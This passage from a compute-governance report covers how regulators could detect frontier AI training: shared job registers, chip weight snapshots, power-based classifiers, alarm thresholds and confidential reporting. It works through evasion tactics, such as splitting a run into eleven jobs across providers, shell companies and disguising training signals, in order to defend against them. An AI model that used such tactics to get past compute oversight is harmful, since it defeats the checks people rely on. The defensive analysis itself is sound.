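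3. It adds up the operations of the customer's possible training jobs that ran one after another.
4. It does the same for jobs that ran at the same time, but only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
5. It combines both kinds and sends the customer's jobs for inspection if either the total or the average speed is too high.

To add up usage across providers, each provider reports its large jobs to the others or to a central body, identifying each customer by a code instead of a name.

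For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a step 2 limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per job. They would set the speed limit low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over three years, the speed limit is about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or the output of 2,600 of the example chips. Splitting a run into consecutive pieces doesn't help a developer avoid this limit, because each piece still runs at full speed.

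The speed limit is too strict to trigger authorization by itself. A customer who rented 3,000 chips for one hour would exceed it while using only 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a twenty-thousandth of the threshold. It would be better to use the speed limit to decide whose jobs to track, and total compute to decide who needs signatures.

The data limit in step 4 is harder to set. Seferis and Fist would multiply the model's size by the expected number of updates, then reduce the result by a few orders of magnitude. For the trillion-parameter model, 2 terabytes times a million updates is 2 million terabytes, and dividing by 1,000 gives a limit of 2,000 terabytes. But a developer that exchanged updates 100 times less often and compressed them 100-fold would send only 200 terabytes, well below the limit.

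Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if the parallel jobs barely need to communicate. For example, a developer could train several experts independently and combine them at the end with some fine-tuning. Researchers have tried this only with models far below the frontier. The provider could still add up the compute used by all of a customer's simultaneous jobs, but the total would include unrelated work.

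### One run in eleven jobs

Suppose providers have to report every job of 10²⁵ FLOP or more, and a developer wants to complete 10²⁶ FLOP without triggering a report. Ten equal jobs would each reach the threshold, so the developer needs eleven jobs of 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. A cluster like the one in the example finishes each job in 2.6 days. The developer rotates the jobs among three providers, A, B and C.

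To continue training smoothly, each new job needs the weights and the extra numbers used to update them, which together take up 12 terabytes. It also loads about 6 terabytes of new text. A shared register of jobs and transfers would include these entries:

| Job | Provider | Days | Data in | Data out | Running total in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0–2.6 | 6 TB | 12 TB | 9.1 × 10²⁴ |
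| 2 | B | 2.6–5.3 | 18 TB | 12 TB | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | C | 5.3–7.9 | 18 TB | 12 TB | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 | C | 13.2–15.8 | 18 TB | 12 TB | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 11 | B | 26.3–28.9 | 18 TB | 2 TB | 10²⁶ |

Without the register, providers A and B would each see 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end, and C would see 2.7 × 10²⁵. No provider would suspect a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, even after adding up all the computing it had done for this customer. The register shows ten transfers in which 12 terabytes leave one provider and the same amount soon arrives at the next. At 100 Gbit/s each transfer takes 16 minutes, so splitting the run delays it by less than three hours.

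The running total reaches 10²⁶ FLOP only when the developer requests the eleventh job, on day 26, when the model has had 91% of its training. If the register alerted the keyholders once a chain of jobs was due to pass 5 × 10²⁵, the alert would come on day 13, when the developer requested the sixth job, and the keyholders would have about 16 days to decide.

The providers would also have to keep records of finished jobs. As written, Seferis and Fist's procedure examines only jobs that are running or waiting to run, so a developer that requested each job only after the previous one had finished would never have more than one on the list. Finished jobs should stay on the list for at least 18 months, the longest Seferis and Fist expect a developer to spend on a run.

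The register could also protect honest customers. Step 3 adds up consecutive jobs without checking whether one used another's weights, so eleven unrelated jobs of the same size would produce the same total. The absence of large transfers between them would be good evidence that they were separate.

A dishonest customer can make transfers harder to match by changing a single weight, which changes the file's fingerprint, or by encrypting the file, padding it or leaving it on a private server for a day. Providers would therefore have to treat any large, unexplained import as a partly trained model, much as the interlocks described earlier do.

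### The five assumptions in late 2026

Seferis and Fist first assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) already named nine of the largest, including Meta, which mainly uses its computing power itself. But a developer that splits a run doesn't need providers that can handle all of it. Over 18 months, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 5,300 of the example chips, or fewer than 500 for each of eleven accounts. Far more than ten companies can rent out 500 chips. Some chips never appear in a provider's records. According to CNAS (2026), Chinese developers have been smuggling chips as well as using foreign hardware remotely.

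The assumption that providers record the necessary measurements is the best supported. Heim and colleagues think providers' billing records and basic technical data are probably enough to detect frontier training and estimate its compute. But providers can't check what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer tested the model, without access to the customer's code and data.

Customer identification is much weaker than Seferis and Fist assume when they write that cloud providers already have to verify who their customers are. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud. Reuters journalists discovered this only by searching Chinese procurement documents.

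*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended mandatory identity checks in the United States, which Microsoft had already proposed. The Biden and Trump administrations also proposed such rules. Yet *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, May 2026) still described restrictions on cloud access as something US policymakers would eventually have to introduce.

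Even knowing each customer's correct name may not be enough. Seferis and Fist's procedure examines one customer at a time, so a run split among eleven shell companies would produce eleven separate totals. Providers would have to find out who owns each company and who pays its bills. They could also search for large transfers between accounts, regardless of whose names the accounts are in.

The fourth assumption is that providers share reports on large jobs. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that providers do this only in part and that the main obstacles are political. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* explains an earlier US proposal that would have required cloud providers to report foreign customers' training runs within fifteen days. The reports would have included the compute, expected dates and security of the weights, and providers would have had to demand the same information from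 foreign resellers.

That proposal would have been a poor defence against splitting. It covered only foreign customers, and a provider had to report a run only if it knew the run could produce a sufficiently capable model. A provider with a single 2.6-day job might not know that. Even if the fifteen-day reporting period began with the first job, the developer could finish five of the eleven jobs before the report was due.

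US constitutional law may also limit sharing. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, discusses the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable government searches. A provider that monitors customers for no purpose of its own might legally count as the government's agent. The article suggests that usage figures may have less protection than encrypted content. A register of chip-hours and transfer sizes would therefore be easier to defend legally than one that required providers to open customers' files.

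Finally, Seferis and Fist assume that developers want to finish within about 18 months. They consider a gate effective if it forces an evader to take three years or more, because other developers will have moved ahead by then. This seems reasonable if the evader wants a lead over everyone else. It is less reassuring if the evader needs only a fixed level of capability, for instance to break into systems that their owners rarely update.

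### Hashed snapshots and random inspections

Inspectors could also look for evidence on the chips themselves, without relying on customers' names or providers' reports. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the following system:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware briefly pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The operator stores this copy, called a snapshot.
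2. The firmware calculates the snapshot's hash and saves it where the operator can't change it.
3. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, with the settings, the data in order and regular copies of the full weights.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the hashes.
5. For each hash, the operator provides the matching transcript. On a separate cluster that both sides trust, the inspectors repeat short stretches of the training to check that the transcript is genuine.

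The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each snapshot.

Shavit anticipated that an operator might report one long run as many short ones, each starting from the previous one's weights. He proposes requiring every run to start from weights that a known random number generator produces from a short seed. Jobs 2 to 11 in the example would fail this test, because the operator could not find a short seed that generated partly trained weights. Honest fine-tuning would fail it too, so the operator would have to declare it as a continuation and add its compute to the original run's total.

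Inspectors don't need to examine many chips. Suppose an operator with 100,000 chips spends a year on a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilisation the run needs about 8,000 chips, so a randomly chosen chip has an 8% chance of being part of it. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will have at least one after 30 days. One inspection then has a 0.08 × 0.95 = 7.6% chance of finding evidence. The chance that n inspections all miss is 0.924ⁿ, so a 90% chance of detection requires

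n = ln 0.1 ÷ ln 0.924 ≈ 29.1,

or 30 inspections over the year. Shavit's own estimate is about 60 a year for a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. His figure is higher mainly because he assumes that chips work at their peak speed, which means that fewer of them take part.

However, a snapshot from before the run passes the threshold doesn't prove a violation, because a permitted run could have stopped there. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice the threshold. To catch a run by the time it reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would have to look for undeclared runs above 5 × 10²⁵. Only inspections in the second half of the year would then count, so inspectors would need to carry out about 60 a year instead of 30.

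Shavit proves that an operator can't lower the chance of detection by spreading a run over more chips and using each one so briefly that most never save a snapshot. The total chip time stays the same, so the expected number of snapshots does too. Fewer of them fall on the same chip, so more chips end up with evidence.

For example, a piece of about 10²⁵ FLOP takes roughly 300,000 chip-days. If 10,000 chips work for 30 days, about 9,500 of them will hold a snapshot. If 100,000 chips work for three days, each has only a 26% chance of holding one, but about 26,000 still will. The theorem also applies when different groups of chips take turns, as in a sequential split. (The printed proof omits a logarithm from one derivative, but the result is correct.) Using fewer chips for longer helps the operator slightly, but even if the run takes 100 times as long, the chance of detection falls by less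 than 5%.

If several operators each contribute a few chips, inspecting only one of them may miss the run. Shavit suggests treating all the world's chips as one stock. Scaling his estimate to Koopmanschap and Barten's 20.2 million chips gives about 15,000 inspections a year for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. At his rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, 15 people could do the work, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

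The inspections require few resources compared with the systems they depend on. Every chip needs suitable firmware and an entry in a register of owners, and many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. The firmware also has to find the weights in memory and recognise jobs that have none, such as climate models. Until firmware can do this, Shavit would exempt some chips, which an operator could then use for training.

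No one has a reliable test for fake transcripts either. Researchers have defeated earlier versions of the check in step 5, and Shavit leaves a provably secure version to future work. Monthly inspections could also come too late to stop a 29-day run. Tamper-evident seals have the same weakness.

### When the operator owns the chips or a provider won't share

Seferis and Fist's method works only if the provider is willing to expose the customer, so it is weak against a company that trains on its own chips. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover such companies, so that calling work internal doesn't exempt it. But a company planning a secret run could list the eleven jobs as separate products and leave transfers between its own buildings out of the register. Inspectors would need evidence that the company can't write itself, such as protected logs on the chips or Shavit's snapshots.

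Evidence gathered from outside a data centre is less useful for detecting a split run. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorized training and data centres. Some of these methods need little or no access to the suspected country and might reveal an undeclared data centre, but they are unlikely to show that several jobs in a declared one belong to the same model.

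Rahman warns that operators can also avoid registration by splitting their hardware into small clusters. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) concedes that its own proposed agreement, the source of the 16-H100 limit discussed earlier, didn't sufficiently address this threat.

If a provider refuses to share its records, the gap may still be visible. In the example, if provider C stayed out of the register, the remaining eight jobs would add up to only 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But on three occasions, 12 terabytes would leave provider B for an unknown destination, and 12 terabytes would arrive at provider A 2.6 days later. The gate could treat any weights from outside the register as having had an unknown amount of training, and require authorization before anyone trained them further.

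If the developer ran all eleven jobs at provider C, the register would contain nothing about them. Heim and colleagues think the scheme's success depends on adoption by many countries, since developers could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. Governments could refuse to let chipmakers supply any provider that doesn't report. This would limit provider C's growth, but provider C would still have the 100,000 chips it needs for the run.

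## Setting the alarm level and handling false positives

All the checks described so far will sometimes flag honest work, so a gate that stopped chips at every flag would be unusable. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has a false-positive rate of 3.06%. If all 100,000 chips in the example cluster were running inference, it would flag about 3,060 of them in each 30-second window. If these errors were random, about 98% of the chips would be falsely flagged at least once within an hour.

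The classifier estimates the probability that each window contains training, and whoever runs it decides how high that probability must be to raise an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to choose a low level to catch every training run, and a cloud provider to choose a higher one to spare its customers false alarms. Lowering the level reduces missed training runs but increases false alarms, while collecting more evidence before raising an alarm can reduce both.

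### Pooling windows and chips

Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only after it has flagged 3 of 5 consecutive windows. If errors were random and occurred 3.06% of the time, the chance of at least three in five windows would be

10 × 0.0306³ × 0.9694² + 5 × 0.0306⁴ × 0.9694 + 0.0306⁵ ≈ 0.00027.

About 27 chips in the cluster would then be in alarm at any moment, instead of 3,060. The monitor would still catch nearly every chip that was training, because the classifier recognises 98.9% of training windows.

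Errors that persist don't average out like this. If 1,000 of the chips run a program that the classifier misclassifies every time, all 1,000 will stay in alarm however many windows the monitor waits for. Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that many errors do persist. Their classifier's accuracy was 98.15% with 5-second windows and never rose above 99.0% with windows of up to two minutes. Random errors should have almost vanished with 24 times as much data.

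Pooling across chips has the same limit, because all the chips in a job usually run the same program. If the errors of any two chips have a correlation of ρ, then n chips reduce random error only as much as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent chips would. With 5,000 chips and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 10.

Kimpson and colleagues pool evidence over a day of readings from a building's power meter. They compare each five-minute window with 5,000 simulated windows of honest work and calculate p, the share that look at least as much like training. They convert p into a score of 1 ÷ (2√p), multiply the scores together, and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A typical honest window, with p = 0.5, scores 0.71, so the product shrinks. A window with p = 0.01 scores 5, and five of those in a row give 3,125, which is enough for an alarm.

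For independent honest windows, the average score is at most about 1, which limits the chance of reaching 1,000 to about one in 1,000, however long monitoring lasts. In 2,000 simulated days of honest work, the test raised three false alarms. But this limit depends on the windows being independent, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that false alarms in a real building might not be. If a machine in the building kept p at 0.01, it would set off the alarm within 25 minutes.

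Testers therefore can't calculate the error rate per job from the error rate per window alone. They have to measure how often the gate misjudges whole jobs.

### How many alarms are real

The gate needs to judge only jobs of at least 14 million chip-hours, or groups of jobs that add up to that much. The 20.2 million frontier chips counted earlier could complete about 1,000 such jobs a month. Suppose that 10 of these 1,000 jobs really are training runs above the threshold, and that the gate detects 99% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest:

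- real alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- false alarms: 990 × 0.03 = 29.7
- share of alarms that are real: 9.9 ÷ 39.6 = 25%.

In Rahman and Tajdari's experiments, 97.4% of the windows labelled as training were training. This figure is much higher than in the example, where only 1% of the jobs are frontier training runs, because more than half of their windows came from training, as their error rates imply.

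The table changes only the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | 99 | 9% |
| 3% | 9.9 | 29.7 | 25% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 1 | 91% |

A stricter alarm level would also miss more training. If it cut the false positive rate to 0.3% and lowered the detection rate to 90%, three-quarters of the alarms would be real, but one frontier run in ten would go undetected.

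The share of real alarms will probably be lower than 25%, because honest developers request authorization in advance. If they have already done so for nine of the ten frontier runs, the gate has to detect one run among the remaining 991 jobs. It would raise about 30 false alarms and one real one, so only about 3% of alarms would be real.

A second check helps more if its errors have different causes from the first's. Suppose inspectors follow up each alarm by checking whether the model's weights have changed, and this check has the same error rates as the first. About half of the jobs that both checks flag would then be undeclared frontier runs. A second classifier that also used power readings would help less, since both classifiers might misclassify the same programs.

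Thirty false alarms a month worldwide is manageable if each one leads to a few questions, but would be far too many if each one shut down a data centre.

### Honest work that resembles training

Some workloads are much more likely than others to cause these false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power draw of five workloads that don't train a model, including a scientific-style program with a regular cycle, inference requests arriving in regular bursts, and a program that calculates gradients without updating the weights. They then applied three classification rules, each of which had perfectly separated ordinary training from ordinary inference. With the false-positive rate set to 1% on ordinary inference, every rule labelled each of the five workloads as training at least 97% of the time.

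**Large scientific simulations** could trigger false alarms because they often repeat the same calculation and exchange data after each step. Measurements on single chips are more encouraging than the simulated power readings. Kimpson ran a classifier on 57 minutes of current readings from non-AI programs, some of them deliberately periodic, and it raised no alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp's 25 non-AI workloads include Fourier transforms and sparse matrix multiplication, which are building blocks of many simulations. But single-chip measurements don't capture the pattern produced when thousands of chips wait for one another. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 65 runs of scientific software but don't report a separate false-positive rate for them.

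**Large-scale serving** can cause false alarms when the operator uses separate chips for prefill (reading users' prompts). Kimpson's classifier flagged 4% of prefill windows even though its training data included those same recordings. Three other classifiers had not been trained on his prefill recordings, and two of them flagged all of it. An operator that moved prefill to a separate group of 20,000 chips could therefore set off an alarm without changing what it offers the public.

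**Evaluation runs** test a finished model on large sets of questions. The chips may process these in synchronised batches, and Kimpson and colleagues expect this could produce a cycle like the one in training. Researchers who study how a model works may also calculate gradients without changing any weights. An inspector would have to check the weights to confirm that no training had taken place.

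**Many small experiments** can cause a false positive even when the classifier is correct. If a laboratory trains 1,000 unrelated models with 10²³ FLOP each, the classifier correctly labels all of them as training, but the gate wrongly counts them as one run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The laboratory needs to show that no experiment used another's weights or outputs, which the records of data transfers described earlier could confirm.

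Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list, for each building, of the power signals that come from the equipment itself, as physicists do when they search for gravitational waves. They point out that an operator who knows the list could adjust a training run to imitate one of the exempt signals. Exempting a type of work carries the same risk, so an exemption should depend on further evidence, such as unchanged weights.

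### Matching the response to the evidence

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but doesn't by itself prove a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from its declared work. Cloud providers could carry out most of the possible responses under Heim and colleagues' proposal, which would have them keep records, verify what customers do and restrict access for those who break the rules.

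The table shows what each response would cost on the example cluster at the earlier price of $5.60 per chip-hour, assuming a training job saves its progress every hour.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Effect if the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | Almost none | Preserves evidence |
| Query the operator | Staff time | Demands an explanation, but also warns the operator |
| Slow to half speed | $6.7 million a day | Doubles the time left until the threshold |
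| Pause at a checkpoint | $13.4 million a day | Halts the run and leaves the saved weights with the operator |
| Stop at once | $13.4 million a day, plus up to $560,000 of lost work | Halts the run up to an hour sooner |

Stopping a run immediately has little advantage over pausing it at the next checkpoint, because in the hour before that checkpoint the run would advance by only 0.14% of the threshold.

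These figures exclude the harm to users, which could be much greater. A training run can resume from its checkpoint after a wrongful pause, but a chatbot's customers lose the service during the pause. Even slowing the chips to half speed could make a busy service unusable. For public services, inspectors should check the weights before anyone slows or pauses the chips.

Logging is mild enough to use at a low alarm level. Petrie and Aarne suggest the logs could stay with the developer until an incident makes them relevant, as with an aircraft's black box. Regulators could also receive the logs after a delay, when the logs no longer reveal the latest methods.

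Pausing a job makes sense only if the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the alarm is real, exceeds the cost of a wrongful pause, multiplied by the chance that the alarm is false. If 25% of alarms are real, the harm has to be at least three times the cost. If 3% are real, the harm has to be about 30 times the cost, or $400 million for a one-day pause of the example cluster. Secret training that could help someone seize power might well justify a pause even then, but a query would often achieve as much at far lower cost.

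Inspectors usually have time to query the operator before pausing a job. If the alarm comes on day 3 of the example run, the cluster needs another 26 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so inspectors could give the operator a week to answer and still have 19 days left. If the alarm comes on day 28, they should pause the job first and ask afterwards. The gate therefore needs at least two alarm levels, a low one for logs and queries and a high one for pauses. The high level should take account of how close the job is to the threshold. Refusing to answer a query should also count towards a pause.

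### Contesting an alarm

A developer could easily disprove many false alarms by showing inspectors its code, but the code may be its most valuable secret. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead provide a minimal example of the same error on a different, compliant workload. For a service with an unusual prefill system, this might work as follows:

1. The developer writes a small program that runs a public model on random text, with the same batch sizes and timing as the real service.
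2. It gives the program to the inspectors, who can read all of it because it contains no secrets.
3. The inspectors run the program on their own chips and confirm that no weights change.
4. They feed the readings to the classifier. If it raises the same alarm, it can't distinguish this kind of prefill from training.

The example proves that the classifier can make this mistake, but not that it did so in the disputed case, because real training could produce the same readings. If the classifier flags all prefill of this kind, its alarm provides no evidence about the service either way. The inspectors would need something else to clear the job, such as an attestation that its weights haven't changed.

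Retraining the classifier to accept a harmless program after a successful appeal might also allow a developer to disguise training as that program. Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could keep modifying a forbidden workload until it passed, and that it would be difficult to keep the classifier secret from a state. Inspectors should therefore retest the classifier against all known disguises after every correction.

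Petrie and Aarne also propose running each updated classifier on old logs to look for violations that earlier versions missed. This would deter operators who fear being caught later, and it could clear developers whom an earlier version wrongly flagged.

Appeals need a deadline, because the developer loses the time spent waiting even if the appeal succeeds. A public service should normally keep running during an appeal, with closer logging. A job near the threshold should stay paused unless the developer can show that its weights are unchanged.

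### Acceptance tests

Petrie and Aarne include infrequent false positives among their design goals and call for tests both by people trying to evade the classifier and by ordinary users. Before a classifier can pause jobs, it should pass at least these tests:

- **Unseen disguises.** A separate team should design disguises after the classifier is final. The worst result matters more than the average, because an evader will choose the disguise that works best. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, five of the 20 families of disguise had detection rates below 90%, although the average was higher.
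- **Unseen honest work.** Kimpson recommends leaving some permitted workloads out of the training data as well as some attacks. Otherwise testers won't discover problems such as the false alarms on prefill.
- **Unseen hardware.** A gate has to work on new chip models, and on chips from Google, AMD and Huawei as well as Nvidia's.
- **Full-size clusters.** Experiments on eight chips and simulated buildings aren't enough. Runs that the keyholders have approved provide a convenient test, since everyone knows that they are training.
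- **Independent testers.** The classifier's designers shouldn't choose the final test data or decide whether it has passed.

Confirming a low false-positive rate takes many test jobs. To show with 95% confidence that the gate wrongly flags fewer than 1% of jobs, testers need about 300 honest jobs with no false alarms. For 0.1%, they need about 3,000, which is as many large jobs as the world's frontier chips could complete in three months. Shorter jobs would be quicker to test but might not behave like large ones.

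The published experiments are much too short to establish a low false-alarm rate. Kimpson's monitor raised no false alarms while a chip was generating text, but that test lasted less than half an hour, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 false alarms per hour. At that rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce 630,000 false alarms an hour. A new gate should therefore spend its first months only logging alarms and sending queries. It could start pausing jobs once inspectors have investigated enough alarms to know how often its alarms are false.

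### Signs that the gate is failing

A sudden increase in alarms after an operator changes its software is easy to notice, but gradual changes matter too. In an exploratory test, Kimpson recorded about four minutes of a chip's normal work as the reference for later checks. The checks flagged 11% of the rest of that day's run and 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Inspectors should therefore record normal work over several days and track the false-positive rate for each type of job.

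A lack of alarms is more dangerous than false alarms, because a broken monitor can produce the same lack of alarms as an honest cluster. When Kimpson's reference recordings were contaminated with a small amount of training, his monitor missed every window of one disguised run but still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training.

Inspectors therefore need to run known training jobs as tests, at times the monitoring staff can't predict, and disguise some of them. They should recheck the gate if it misses a test job, or if a whistleblower or a chip inspection reveals a run that it never flagged.

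## Keeping workload data confidential from the keyholders

A keyholder could be a rival government or an official with friends at a competing company, so whatever a developer tells the keyholders may reach its competitors. But keyholders who know nothing about a run can't judge whether to allow it. To prevent a seizure of power, they mainly need to know how large the run is, which chips it will use, who will control the finished model and how it will be tested. They don't need the code, the training data or the model's design.

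### What a request gives away

A request for the example run might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The developer's name | Who is about to train a frontier model |
| Chips | Identification numbers of 100,000 chips at one site | The cluster's size, and where to find the weights |
| Period | 1 March to 5 April | When the model will be ready |
| Compute | 10²⁶ FLOP, plus a 10% margin | The model's approximate size |
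| Starting point | New weights, or the fingerprint of an earlier model | Whether the developer is extending an older model |
| Kind of training | Pre-training, then reinforcement learning | The developer's methods, especially if the entry gives the share of each |
| Data | Text and code, with some synthetic data | The model's intended strengths |
| Access before release | Names of the teams | Whom a spy should approach |
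| Planned tests | Cyber attacks, hidden loyalties | What the developer expects the model to be able to do |

Even the total compute says a lot about the model. A common rule of thumb for efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with N parameters, the formula 6 × parameters × tokens then becomes 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so

N = √(10²⁶ ÷ 120) ≈ 9.1 × 10¹¹.

A rival who knew a run's total training compute and assumed the usual 20 training tokens per parameter would estimate that the model has 0.91 trillion parameters, only 9% below the true figure of 1 trillion. The estimate is less accurate if the developer used a different ratio. At 100 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model with only 0.4 trillion parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, this method estimates only the active parameters.

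Rounding the total doesn't hide much, because the model's size grows with the square root of the total. A keyholder who knows only that the total is between 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP can still infer that the model has between 0.9 and 1.3 trillion parameters. Raising the top of the range to 10²⁷ FLOP would extend the possible sizes to 2.9 trillion parameters, but approving the whole range would let the developer use up to ten times the compute it needs.

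Several fields together reveal more than each does alone. If the request gave the run's exact duration, 29 days, anyone could divide the compute by the cluster's peak output over that time and find that the chips run at 40% utilisation, which shows how efficient the developer's software is. If the request gives a permitted period of 35 days instead, the same division gives 33%, which hides the true figure.

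The main ways to limit disclosure are listed here from the most revealing to the least:

| Protection | What the keyholders receive | What they have to trust | Cost for large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Full records, months later | That nobody altered the records | Storage |
| Pseudonyms | Records of jobs without names | Whoever can decode the names | Very low |
| Content-free telemetry | Power, temperature and similar readings | The counters or probes | No measurable slowdown for simple counters |
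| Hashed records | Fingerprints, and the results of spot checks | The recording equipment and the facility that does the checks | Not yet measured |
| Attested software | The program's identity and its output | The chip's manufacturer and physical security | 10–13% for 16-bit training on eight chips |
| Local checks | A yes or no | The processor that does the check | Depends on the hardware |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A yes or no, with a mathematical proof | The data that goes into the proof | Far too high for a whole training run |

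### What the readings reveal

Rahman and Tajdari call their nine chip counters privacy-preserving because the readings never include weights or training data. They contrast this with a method based on Nvidia's detailed profiling software, which makes workloads take 13 to 54 times as long.

Meter readings can reveal secrets even when they exclude the workload's content. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers recovered the design and weights of neural networks from physical traces. Other researchers reconstructed users' text from information about which experts a mixture-of-experts model had used.

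One reading per second may be enough to estimate the size of a model in training. Suppose a rival notices that the example cluster's power rises and falls every 2.4 seconds, the length of one training step. At 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, a step takes 9.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Dividing by 6 gives

parameters × tokens per step = 1.6 × 10¹⁹.

If the rival guesses that each step uses 16 million tokens, the estimate is exactly 1 trillion parameters. It doesn't rely on the 20-token rule, so the rival could use it to check the first estimate.

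Slower sampling should protect users' text better. If a chatbot writes 50 tokens per second in each conversation, one reading per second averages over 50 tokens from every conversation on the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe takes 200,000 readings per token. Reducing the sampling rate 256-fold barely affected their classifier, but that still leaves about 780 readings per token. Inspectors could therefore start with one reading per second and use faster probes only to investigate alarms.

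Averaging the readings over a minute would also hide the 2.4-second rhythm, but classifiers use that rhythm to recognise training. It would be better to classify the readings on site and send out only each job's label, its total compute and any alarms, which are all the keyholders need. The readings themselves, about 2.25 trillion from nine counters on 100,000 chips over 29 days, would stay on site.

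Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs only five seconds of readings, so the equipment could delete them almost immediately. But inspectors need old readings to settle appeals and test improved classifiers. The operator could keep encrypted readings for 18 months, the period suggested earlier for records of finished jobs, while the inspectors keep only a hash of them to detect changes.

### Checks that release only the result

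FlexHEG processors could certify that a run is within its limit without revealing the total. Petrie and Aarne want such checks to be automatic, so that auditors never need the details of a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly argues that a model test that can output only "pass" or "fail" leaves little room for stealing information.

Keyholders could still learn a lot by asking many questions. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, enough to narrow a parameter count known to be below 2 trillion to a range of about 2 billion. The developer should therefore see the list of questions before the run, and the keyholders shouldn't be able to add questions later without telling the developer.

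In *flexHEG*, a talk on what such hardware must do, Davidad proposes an even stricter arrangement. The owner would still decide who can read its data, and the authorities would decide only whether a computation may run. The system would have to work even in a building whose data link lets data in but not out. Chips could receive licences over this link and stop when the licences ran out. The keyholders would learn nothing after giving their approval, not even that an alarm had gone off, so enforcement would depend on the chips stopping reliably.

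When keyholders want a model tested, the developer may want to protect the weights, and the testers may want to keep their questions secret so that nobody can train the model to behave well on those questions alone. Petrie and colleagues propose hardware that reveals only the result to each side, and they report that there is already a prototype using existing technology. Keyholders would learn more about the danger of a model from such a test than from the model's parameter count.

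Existing chips can run private checks in trusted execution environments, which also encrypt data while the chip is working on it. The resulting slowdown is now fairly well known for a single server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with and without this protection on eight B200 chips. Inference lost about 1–3% of its speed when well configured, but often 30–40% with standard software. Training took 10–13% longer with 16-bit numbers and 24% longer in a test with 8-bit numbers. Nearly all of the training slowdown came from encrypting data as it moved between chips.

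If the 10–13% slowdown held for the example run, it would add three to four days and $39–51 million. But the slowdown could be much greater on a full cluster, because confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a chip's memory and the network card. Data for other servers has to go through the main processors instead, at about 10 GB per second for each chip. At that speed, the gradient exchange that took a third of a second in the earlier example would take about 1.6 seconds, out of a 2.4-second step. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure training across several servers. They also work for a company in the confidential computing business, and they measured the slowdown but didn't test the protection's security.

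Nvidia's confidential mode turns off detailed profiling because the profiler could leak protected data. A FLOP meter that relied on the profiler's counters might need its own protected connection to them.

O'Gara and colleagues write that today's trusted execution environments weren't designed to withstand an operator with unsupervised physical access. An operator that broke into one might forge a "yes" for the keyholders, which would undermine the gate but not expose the developer's secrets to them. A monitoring program with too much access is a bigger risk to the developer. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the risk of a leak grows with the number of resources the monitor can read, so a program that reads counters is safer than one that reads the chip's memory.

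### Hashes, delays and pseudonyms

Keyholders can also accept a fingerprint of the data and ask for the data itself only if they have doubts. Shavit's system does this with snapshots of the weights. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply the idea to everything that enters or leaves a data centre:

1. Equipment on the network cables calculates a hash of each record and sends it to the inspectors.
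2. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of this signal, so the operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving.
3. The operator stores the original records.
4. The inspectors choose some hashes, either at random or because of a dispute.
5. The operator sends the matching records to a secure facility, which checks them without showing them to the inspectors.

If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 3,200 checks, the inspectors have a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsified 0.1% of its records, however much data the building handles. The design makes it harder to get the results of a secret run out unnoticed, but doesn't directly prevent the run. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The secure facility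 would still have to repeat AI computations exactly, which is difficult.

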